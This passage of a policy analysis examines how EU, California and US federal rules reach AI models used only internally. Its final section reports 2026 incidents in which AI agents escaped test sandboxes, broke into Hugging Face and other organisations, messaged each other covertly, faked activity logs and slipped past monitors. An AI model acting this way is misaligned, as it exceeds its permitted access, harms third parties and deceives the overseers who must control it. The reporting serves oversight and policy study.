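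The argument against coverage begins with the wording of Article 2. A single sentence mentions both placing on the market and putting into service for systems, but only placing on the market for models, and the omission looks deliberate. Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and a developer could argue that a model it never sells remains at that stage permanently. Coverage would then depend on a rule that appears in Recital 97 but in no article. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of another recital, on scientific research, because recitals cannot depart from the articles. A developer could use the same principle to challenge the third step above.

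Some of the Act's duties also support the reading that it excludes internal models. A provider of a general-purpose model must prepare documentation for companies that build on the model, but an internal model has no such companies. The Act defines systemic risks as ones that can spread "at scale across the value chain", and a developer might argue that an unreleased model has no value chain. The counterargument is that a flaw in an internal model can spread through the successors it helps to train. Recital 110 mentions the risk of models training other models.

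Much of the public argument that the Act covers internal models comes from people connected with Apollo Research. Pistillo also co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, and Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes a memorandum's argument that the Act can apply once a company releases a system "either internally or externally". Apollo acknowledges that some uncertainty remains about general-purpose models. Kwon and Casper also read the Act as covering systems that a company uses itself. The Commission's 2024 answer supports this reading for models with systemic risk. Pistillo also sets out the opposing case, mainly to test the argument for coverage. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers internal models only "in some cases", which would be consistent with a narrower reading of the Act but is not a legal argument.

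Neither the AI Office nor the Court of Justice appears to have decided the question, which Pistillo called open in May. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. The two issues are related because such models may not yet be in service.

When European staff use the agents, the argument for coverage is stronger than the argument against it, because otherwise the fourth point of Recital 97 would have little effect on internal models. But the argument relies heavily on a recital, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge it in court.

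### How releasing one version can bring in the others

Companies often release one version of a model and keep others for internal use. The guidelines are much clearer about these cases. The Commission considers a model's life to begin at the start of its large pre-training run, the first and broadest stage of training. Anything the same company later develops from that run is legally the same model, both before and after release.

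An unfiltered version for staff is therefore part of the same model as the filtered version the company sells. The company must continuously assess and reduce systemic risks throughout the model's life, including those from the internal version. If Anthropic and OpenAI keep training older base models, as Vladimir Nesov thinks likely, some of their internal models may legally be part of models they have already released.

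A developer that intends to release a model should also estimate its total training compute before pre-training begins. If it expects to exceed 10^25 operations, it must notify the Commission within two weeks. In principle, the Commission could learn of the model months before anyone uses it, and far earlier than California would. But the Commission's FAQ describes this as a duty to report models "to be placed on the EU market". A developer that never plans to release its model, and does not consider internal use to be placing it on the market, therefore has a reason not to notify the Commission.

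A developer that contests the presumption of systemic risk must still carry out its duties while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission will not accept safeguards as grounds for an exemption, so a developer that uses a model internally could not avoid the duties by showing that only a few trusted employees have access. It could, however, count those controls toward reducing the risk.

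### What the Code of Practice adds

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Its Safety and Security chapter concerns models with systemic risk. Signing the Code does not bring a model under the Act, so the dispute over whether the Act covers internal use also affects the Code. For models the Act covers, the Code makes the Act's general duties more specific.

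Signatories promise to assess systemic risk "along the entire model lifecycle" and to proceed with development, release or use only if they determine that the risk is acceptable. "Use" includes the signatory's own use, according to the glossary that Pistillo quotes. The promise therefore restricts internal work, although each signatory decides for itself whether the risk is acceptable. The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk, so signatories must test for it.

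When signatories place a model on the market, they must give the AI Office a Model Report with the full results. The report must describe how the company has used and expects to use the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI. An internal research model could therefore appear in the report on a product it helps to improve, even if it has no report of its own. However, the description only has to be "high-level" and might not reveal how capable the internal model is.

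Signatories must update their reports when a model's capabilities change materially, for example through further training or access to new tools. This addresses the problem in Kwon and Casper's example of a model that a company assesses in January and changes throughout February. In Europe, connecting the model to private code and training systems could require a new assessment, whereas in California that depends on the company's own framework. But the European requirement doesn't cover a model that has never reached the market in the legal sense, because the company never owed a report on it.

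Signatories must also report serious incidents. The guidelines interpret the Act's own reporting duty to include serious cybersecurity breaches, such as theft of a model's weights or a model copying its own weights out of the company. California requires theft of weights to be reported only if someone is hurt or killed.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one relevant here. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

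Meta still has to comply with the Act. A company that does not sign the Code must explain to the AI Office how it meets its duties, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission will focus on checking whether signatories follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account when it sets a fine.

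### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, require safeguards and order a recall. It can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the example company, the limit would be:

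3% × $20 billion = $600 million

That is 600 times California's maximum for a single violation. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Commission can evaluate models before release, which would help with a model that a company is using internally while it prepares a launch. The Commission still needs staff to use this access, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the powers took effect.

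The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. On September 11, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesperson warned that "in extreme cases" the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall is a weak threat against a model that has no customers. An order to add safeguards would be more useful, if the Commission has authority over the model at all.

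By October, Euronews was describing the Commission's inquiries as an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic. In November the Commission asked both companies for more details. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), it asked about the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. These questions go well into internal practice, but a company that answers them does not concede that the Act covers its internal models. By late November, the Commission had reportedly gone no further than requesting information.

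On November 16, the AI Office gave the Act's advisory forum an overview of recent technological developments, including the automation of AI research. An open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk also summarizes, argues that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs to be able to verify those declarations, for example about compute.

The AI Office has also opened a confidential whistleblower channel. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in Yicai, describes it as open to people who work with AI providers. That could include the research engineers whom California's whistleblower provisions probably leave out. The article also quotes Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complaining that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company blog post.

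The EU's digital omnibus, a package of amendments to its technology laws, postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, and those for high-risk systems built into regulated products to August 2, 2028, but it did not postpone enforcement for general-purpose models. From December 2, 2026, it also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content depicting people without their consent. None of these changes resolves whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market.

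### The example model in Europe

The result for the example model depends on who uses the agents and what else the company does with the same pre-training run.

| Situation | Is the model under the Act's model rules? |
|---|---|
| Researchers in the EU use the agents to improve the next product | Probably, through Recital 97 |
| Only staff in the United States use the agents, and European colleagues receive the results | Doubtful |
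| The company built the model solely for controlled scientific experiments | Probably not, under Article 2(6) |
| The company sells another version from the same pre-training run in the EU | Yes, and its duties include the internal version |

The second situation is doubtful because Article 2(1)(c) covers foreign *systems* whose output a company uses in the EU but does not mention models. A company could easily arrange its work this way by keeping the agents and everyone who directs them in California and sending only finished research to its European offices.

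The first situation is the closest to the example, assuming the company's European staff include researchers who use the agents. On the broader reading, the company would have to notify the Commission of the model, assess its systemic risks before and during the ten weeks, and reduce them. If it had signed the Code, it would also have to give the AI Office a Model Report and stop using the model if it found the risk unacceptable. The Commission would keep this information confidential. The public might also learn of the model, because a company must publish a summary of the training content for every general-purpose model it places on the market.

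On the narrower reading, the company would have none of these obligations and could run the agents for ten weeks without telling the Commission. The Commission could still ask about the model, but only if it had some reason to suspect the model existed.

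## US federal commitments and powers

No federal statute requires American companies to tell the government about frontier models they use only internally. While Congress considers several bills on frontier AI, the executive branch relies on voluntary agreements, an executive order, and older powers over exports and consumer protection. Most of these measures apply at release or shortly before it. The main exception is the accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026, because its reported commitments on controlling and monitoring models do not depend on release.

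### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection promised the Biden administration to make sure their AI products were safe before releasing them. O'Brien and Miller reported for the Associated Press that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

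The companies' promise to test models applied only to models they released. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights against hackers and insiders. That commitment covers internal models, but it concerns theft, not what the model does inside the company.

President Biden went further in an executive order that October. He used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that gives the president powers over industry, to require reports from any company training or planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The company had to describe the training, its security for the model's weights, and the results of its safety tests. Because these duties began with training, they applied even if the company never released the model.

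Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* recounts. The companies' promises had no legal force, so there was nothing to repeal. The Seoul commitments of 2024 address many of the same issues as those promises in more detail.

### The June 2026 executive order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. Its third section directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities, according to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The agencies must then design a framework through which a developer may ask whether its unreleased model qualifies for review. The developer of a qualifying model can give the government access for up to 30 days before release. Earlier drafts had set this period at 90 days, according to Washington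 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The article also reports that the order encourages developers to give early access to certain operators of critical infrastructure.

Because the 30 days count back from release, the government can miss the start of internal use. Had the order existed during the 42 days when Anthropic used Mythos Preview only internally, and had the company offered the full 30 days, the government would still have missed the first 12:

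42 − 30 = 12 days

The table repeats this calculation for other cases and for the 90-day period in the earlier drafts.

| Case | Internal use before release | Use before government access, 30-day period | Use before government access, 90-day period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 42 days | 12 days | None |
| Example model, if released after ten weeks | 70 days | 40 days | None |
| GPT-4 | About 180 days | About 150 days | About 90 days |
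| Example model, never released | 70 days | All 70 days | All 70 days |

A longer period would have helped only with models that companies eventually released, because it makes no difference to a model without a release date. Anthropic's pause on general releases of new advanced models could therefore keep the government waiting indefinitely, even if the company's staff used those models heavily.

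Using release as the trigger suits the order's main purpose, cybersecurity. Defenders need time to repair their systems before attackers can use a new model, and attackers normally cannot use one that stays inside a company. But this reasoning holds only if the danger comes from outside users and not from the model itself. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so a model could be very good at automating AI research and still not qualify under it.

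The order lets a developer ask about any unreleased model, so a developer may still volunteer an internal one, but the government cannot require it to. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the order authorizes "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models. Just Security adds that the order invokes no existing statute that could support such a requirement, and expects courts to quickly block any attempt to impose one without a legal basis.

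In practice, companies have had less choice about releases than the order suggests. On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited group that the federal government had vetted. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) attributes the decision to pressure from the administration. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. That may be a fair description of releases, but the same pressure has less effect on internal use, because a company that has to wait for permission to sell a model can keep using it for research.

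### What the government has not published

The administration reportedly finalized the framework in early August but declined to make it public. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that leading companies met with officials that week to clear up confusion about the rules, and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to release the framework and develop it openly (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

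In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, that the secrecy leaves it unclear which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether participating companies may still share their models with foreign governments. The first question matters most here because a definition based on capabilities could include an internal model, whereas one based on a planned release would exclude the example model. The third could affect testing by bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

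The government has a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark secret, because developers could otherwise train their models to do badly on known questions, and attackers could learn which abilities the government worries about. The case is weaker for keeping secret the definition of a covered model or the list of a company's duties. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that most employees at AI companies have no security clearance. An engineer who knows how the company uses a model internally may therefore be unable to tell whether the company is honoring its agreement with the government.

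### The export-control action against Anthropic

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the action as a ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. Anthropic restored the models on July 1.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the department apparently acted on a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. It calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because the government had no formal testing process or agreed threshold for deciding that a model was too dangerous.

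The legal theory was that giving foreigners access to the model was a "deemed export". The reasoning has four steps:

1. Export rules restrict certain technical information as well as physical goods.
2. Revealing restricted information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States.
3. A capable model could produce restricted information when a foreign user asks for it.
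4. Giving that user access to the model is therefore an export.

An essay in the Harvard Law Review's blog series on executive power finds the export rules an awkward fit for access to a model. The model's answers do not exist until someone asks for them, so a user who has gained access but asked nothing has only "potential access" to the information. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the export rules for the Commerce Department, has said that potential access does not count as releasing information.

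The department could in principle have put the model itself on its list of controlled items, but this is unlikely, according to the essay, because the bureau rescinded the Biden-era rule that created a category for model weights in May 2025. That category would have been more useful for internal models, since it covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and so could have restricted a company from sending them to an overseas data center.

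Anthropic's customers lost access to the models, but the department's legal theory offers no basis for stopping the company from using them itself, because the theory depends on the nationality of the people who receive the information. A ban on foreigners could include Anthropic's foreign employees, even those working in San Francisco, but not American citizens or permanent residents. If only employees who are citizens or permanent residents read an agent's output, there would be no export.

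### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models under voluntary agreements. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before deployment since 2024, and many of the other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank.

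The agreements allow evaluations before public release, assessments after deployment, and related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A model that CAISI tests before release is still an internal model, and its developer's staff may already be using it, so the government sees some models during internal use. But the developer chooses which models to submit, and it has little reason to submit one it doesn't plan to sell.

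The research provision is broader and could cover a model with no release date. For example, CAISI could use it to study whether research agents evade monitoring. Such research still depends on the company's cooperation, and CAISI cannot order a company to stop using a model if tests show problems.

Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier propose that developers share models with "materially new capabilities" a few weeks before public release, and the James Madison Institute supports the proposal. The capability criterion would add a useful test of which models matter, but a deadline tied to public release would still miss models like Anthropic's Model 2.

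### The September Accord

On September 29, 2026, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* gives the accord's title as the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The companies agreed to four voluntary steps covering internal controls and the staff who oversee them, outside audits, and review by a committee of each company's board.

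The commitment on controls comes closest to covering internal models. Companies are to "monitor the capabilities and alignment" of their models and give oversight staff enough authority to prevent models from hacking or gaining access to technical systems. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes this as protection against unintended system access. A model can gain such access while a company tests it or uses it for research, so limiting the commitment to released models would defeat much of its purpose.

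However, the Accord's phrase "robust internal controls" refers to controls inside a company and does not establish that they cover every internal model. The reported commitments don't specify how capable a model must be to be covered, or require a review before employees start using it. A company could apply the controls to its products and a few large internal projects and still argue that it had met the commitments.

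The Accord set no dates. On December 3, after a meeting with the administration's AI task force, the White House published the deadlines below. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them for all six companies.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
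| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit. This could work well if the auditors help to identify weak points early, but they would then be checking standards they had helped to write. Stan also notes that there is no deadline for auditors to finish their work. An auditor hired on time could therefore report after the company has stopped using the model.

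The auditors' qualifications are another concern. Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors (Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*). Schellman sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit from stricter requirements, but her question is fair because the five deadlines include no requirement like Illinois's that auditors be financially independent.

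The audit reports go to the board committee, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and said that about ten people would watch over it. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, now chairs the task force. The White House has announced no penalty for missing a deadline and no deadline for sharing audits with the public or the task force. The signatories wrote that it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

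### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

Unlike the task force, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can compel companies to produce evidence. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency said people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

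The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, either of which could include internal conduct, but it has no special authority over AI models.

A practice is deceptive if a claim or omission is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. If a company told customers that it monitors every internal agent with access to their data, but left some unmonitored, the FTC could pursue it for the false claim even if no customer had used the model behind those agents. This rule makes public safety promises riskier to break, and it might also apply to the Accord. The FTC would find it harder to use the rule against a company that had made no claim about its internal agents.

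A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. This test fits privacy and security failures much better than the long-term risks of automated research. An internal agent that exposed customers' private data could meet the test, but a model that covertly weakened its successor's safety training probably would not, at least until the successor harmed someone.

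The FTC usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it generally cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice. But its settlements often run for 20 years and can require a security program with regular outside assessments, and a company that fails to comply can face fines. A settlement with an AI company could therefore impose binding controls on internal models, which Congress has never done. Anthropic has warned that the inquiry could lead to significant costs and changes in how it designs its models, according to Axios.

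Duball noticed that Trump left out the FTC when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors after the Accord. The omission probably has little bearing on the inquiry, because the FTC's legal powers do not depend on the Accord and Trump was talking about misuse of AI.

### The example model under federal rules

Suppose the example company has signed the Accord and has a testing agreement with CAISI. Its model's 8 × 10^25 operations would matter much less than under state law, because no published federal terms now in force set a compute threshold.

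| Instrument | Is the never-released model covered? | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 commitments, if it made them | Only by the promise on unreleased weights | Protect the weights from theft |
| June 2026 order | Only if the company volunteers it, as far as the published terms show | Nothing |
| Export controls | Possibly, when foreign staff use it | Perhaps restrict their access |
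| CAISI agreement | Only if the company offers it for testing or research | Nothing without a further agreement |
| September Accord | Probably | Monitor and control the model, and have outsiders audit the controls |
| Consumer protection law | Only through the company's claims or harm to consumers | Avoid deceptive and unfair practices |

Under the Commerce Department's theory, anything restricted that the agents revealed to the company's European staff would be an export. The company could avoid such exports by letting only American staff use the agents, and the research could continue.

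Of these instruments, only the Accord would probably require the company to monitor the agents throughout the ten weeks. If the company had started them on the day it signed, they would have finished on December 8, 23 days before the deadline for hiring an auditor. The board committee might eventually read about the model in an audit report. The government would learn of the model only if the company volunteered the information or an investigator asked for it.

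## How the rules applied when internal models broke out of testing in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from a model that OpenAI never planned to release. Anthropic then searched its records and found that Claude models had also broken into real organizations' systems during tests. Few of the rules on internal models clearly applied to these incidents, mainly because the models were being tested rather than used for work.

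### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. To see their full ability, it ran them without the filters that block such work in its products. The test environment's only intended outside link was a service for installing software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, had 898 tasks, and no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way onto the internet and went looking for the answers, some of which they expected to find at Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident came from the unsolved group, which made up less than a quarter of the test:

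198 ÷ 898 ≈ 22%

In its first statement, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and "an even more capable pre-release model". A week later it corrected this, saying the second model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A rule that starts at release would therefore never cover the prototype, though it would eventually cover a pre-release model.

The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's production servers, took credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Agents running on the prototype did most of this, but agents running on Sol also copied some private data into a public dataset. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence of tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts. An independent review found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged messages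 and files on an improvised message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The timeline draws on the technical report that OpenAI published on August 26.

| Date | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents in training runs leave each other messages and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of it |
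| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert | Staff traced it to ExploitGym and the message board, and advised that the test need not stop |
| July 5–7 | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken control of the software service, makes repairs and restarts the tests | OpenAI's security staff |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contained the intrusion |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was behind it | The public |
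| July 19–20 | A separate alert leads OpenAI to the connection | OpenAI, which told Hugging Face |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role | The public |

Hugging Face, the victim of the attack, noticed it before OpenAI did. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible.

### Anthropic's four cases

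OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. On July 30, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases. In each, the company had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error at Irregular, an outside testing firm, had left the connection open. Anthropic found the cases on July 24 and contacted the affected organizations three days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything.

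The first search missed a case from January, which Anthropic disclosed in September. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Had tried to abandon the task but could not |
| Opus 4.7 | Took a company's user data and deleted records | Recognized that the company was real and continued |
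| Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's systems | Concluded that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Broke into accounts unrelated to the test | Stopped |

In its first report, in July, Anthropic considered the cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the second, in September, it had identified two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning about whether the targets were real, and recklessness in pursuing the task. Anthropic also became less positive about the research model, which had stopped its attack. When staff reran the model from earlier points in the same episode, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped by luck.

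On August 4, OpenAI (2026) disclosed further cases from outside testers. It said that Sol was involved in two of 19 events in which models exceeded their limits during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that an OpenAI model broke into a real website during a test at Irregular.

### Testing or internal deployment

A small number of OpenAI staff used the research prototype for internal research, so the model was in limited internal deployment. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody had assigned them company work.

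This distinction matters under several rules. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", the EU's AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market, and one of California's incident definitions excludes certain evaluations.

Regulating testing lightly makes sense if the test environment is secure, because a company has to test a model before it knows which safeguards the model needs, and it can't measure a dangerous ability with all the safeguards on. If the environment isn't secure, a model may be more dangerous during testing than in normal use. OpenAI later found that the rate at which a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software.

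The boundary of "testing" is also not clear-cut. The first agents to reach the internet did so in May, during training runs. Some of the tasks were as ordinary as completing a spreadsheet, so an agent can seek access it should not have even when no one has asked it to hack.

### Why OpenAI's monitors were not running

OpenAI did not yet monitor every run in which a model used tools, and it did not monitor the ExploitGym tests. It had prioritized monitoring internal deployments and frontier reinforcement learning because they could combine capable models with tools, sensitive systems and network access. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

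OpenAI was relying on a closed environment to contain the model and had no monitor to detect when the environment failed, though it was reasonable to worry less about a model in a closed environment than about a coding agent with access to company systems.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. The estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used hindsight to make the monitors better at recognizing this kind of behavior.

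A rule that only required monitoring would have addressed the gaps in what OpenAI monitored, but not its failure to escalate what staff found. On June 27, two weeks before the break-in, staff had an alert, knew which test was responsible and let it continue. The company says that the leaders who handled the July 5 outage did not understand why the message board mattered, even though one of its teams had seen such activity in May.

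Anthropic had a similar gap. It wrote in August that its monitoring of internal agents had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It generally reviewed only a sample of the evaluation transcripts, after the tests were over. Anthropic later tried its new monitors on the three cases it had disclosed in July. The monitors that block actions in real time worked reliably, but one that reviews transcripts afterward missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated.

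### Whether the prototype was at OpenAI's Critical threshold

Four days after OpenAI's disclosure, Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires a halt to development. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said this was the plain reading. OpenAI did not directly say whether the models had reached that level, but said it would publish its findings after a review.

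The critics have a strong case. The agents exploited several unknown flaws without human direction, much as the Critical definition describes. OpenAI's technical report also concludes that agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments".

Johnson acknowledged that the flaws in this incident may not have been severe enough to meet the threshold, which refers to flaws "of all severity levels". It is also unclear how to rate a single model when hundreds of agents pooled their discoveries and computing power.

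OpenAI's August 26 summary describes the prototype as "highly capable" without rating it. In September the company named Astra as its first model to meet the Critical threshold, which implies that it had not classified the prototype as Critical. OpenAI has not explained why.

The rating made little practical difference for the prototype because by July 25 OpenAI had stopped all training and use of it and of models derived from it. But a Critical rating in July could have affected the company's other models by bringing forward the restrictions it imposed on Astra work on August 7.

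Johnson also revived the February dispute over safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI had argued then that the safeguards applied only to models with long-range autonomy. Agents that spend days on an intrusion plainly have a good deal of it, which is a convincing reply to that argument. But OpenAI could also argue that a test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", so the safeguards might still not have applied.

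### Whether California required a report

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the incident with the definitions in California's SB 53. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, such as an injury, and nobody was hurt. The fourth applies only if three elements are all present.

**Deception of the developer.** In late July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The independent review later found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. This finding makes the deception element much easier to establish.

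**The behavior must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it.** This element was arguably present too, because the law excludes only tests designed to elicit *deception*, and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstated the exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

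Arnold and Llerena consider **a material increase in catastrophic risk** the hardest element to establish, because the damage was small and far from mass casualties. But OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and said that current models present the possibility of a loss of control.

California's Office of Emergency Services decided that no report was necessary. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the incident "did not meet the threshold". He spoke 16 days before the evidence about the faked logs came out. The office later told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Neither statement identifies the missing element, so one can only infer that it was the third.

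The Anthropic cases are less likely to qualify as critical safety incidents. Anthropic found no attempt by Claude to conceal its actions, so even the first element would be hard to prove.

If California had required a report on the Hugging Face incident, it would have been due on August 4, 15 days after OpenAI made the connection. The report might have contained much less than OpenAI's 37-page voluntary technical report. According to the text of the law on CounselStack, the state's form must ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it was associated with internal use. The question about internal use would have been awkward to answer, because OpenAI could have argued that a test is not use.

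New York's and Illinois's laws, which were not yet in effect, share California's definition and would not have settled the matter either.

### Whether Europe required a report

Küsters points out in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents relates to market access and that the Act exempts testing before that stage. On that reading, OpenAI had no duty to report what its prototype did.

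OpenAI may have had to report GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the break-in, even though the prototype did more damage, if Sol was already on the EU market when the break-in happened. OpenAI had announced a limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June, before the break-in. No European authority has publicly taken this position. A similar argument could apply to Opus 4.7, which Anthropic tested before release but was already selling when it discovered the case.

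*EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an official who said on July 31 that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public. The EU's Code of Practice allows five days for reporting a cybersecurity breach. On July 20 OpenAI worked out what had happened, and it published the next day, so its notice must have met the deadline if the five days start when a company understands what happened. For Anthropic, five days from discovery would have ended on July 29, the day before it published, so the known dates don't show whether it met the deadline. It is also unclear whether either notice was a formal incident report or a courtesy.

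The Commission has confirmed that OpenAI filed a formal report on a different case. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that the company's agents occupied a disused German website for two months and wrote about 18,000 posts there, mostly to message each other. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. The Commission would not say when it received the report or which duty it was meant to fulfill. The filing shows that OpenAI was willing to report misbehavior by its agents, but not that it accepts a legal duty to do so for internal models.

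### Investigations since August

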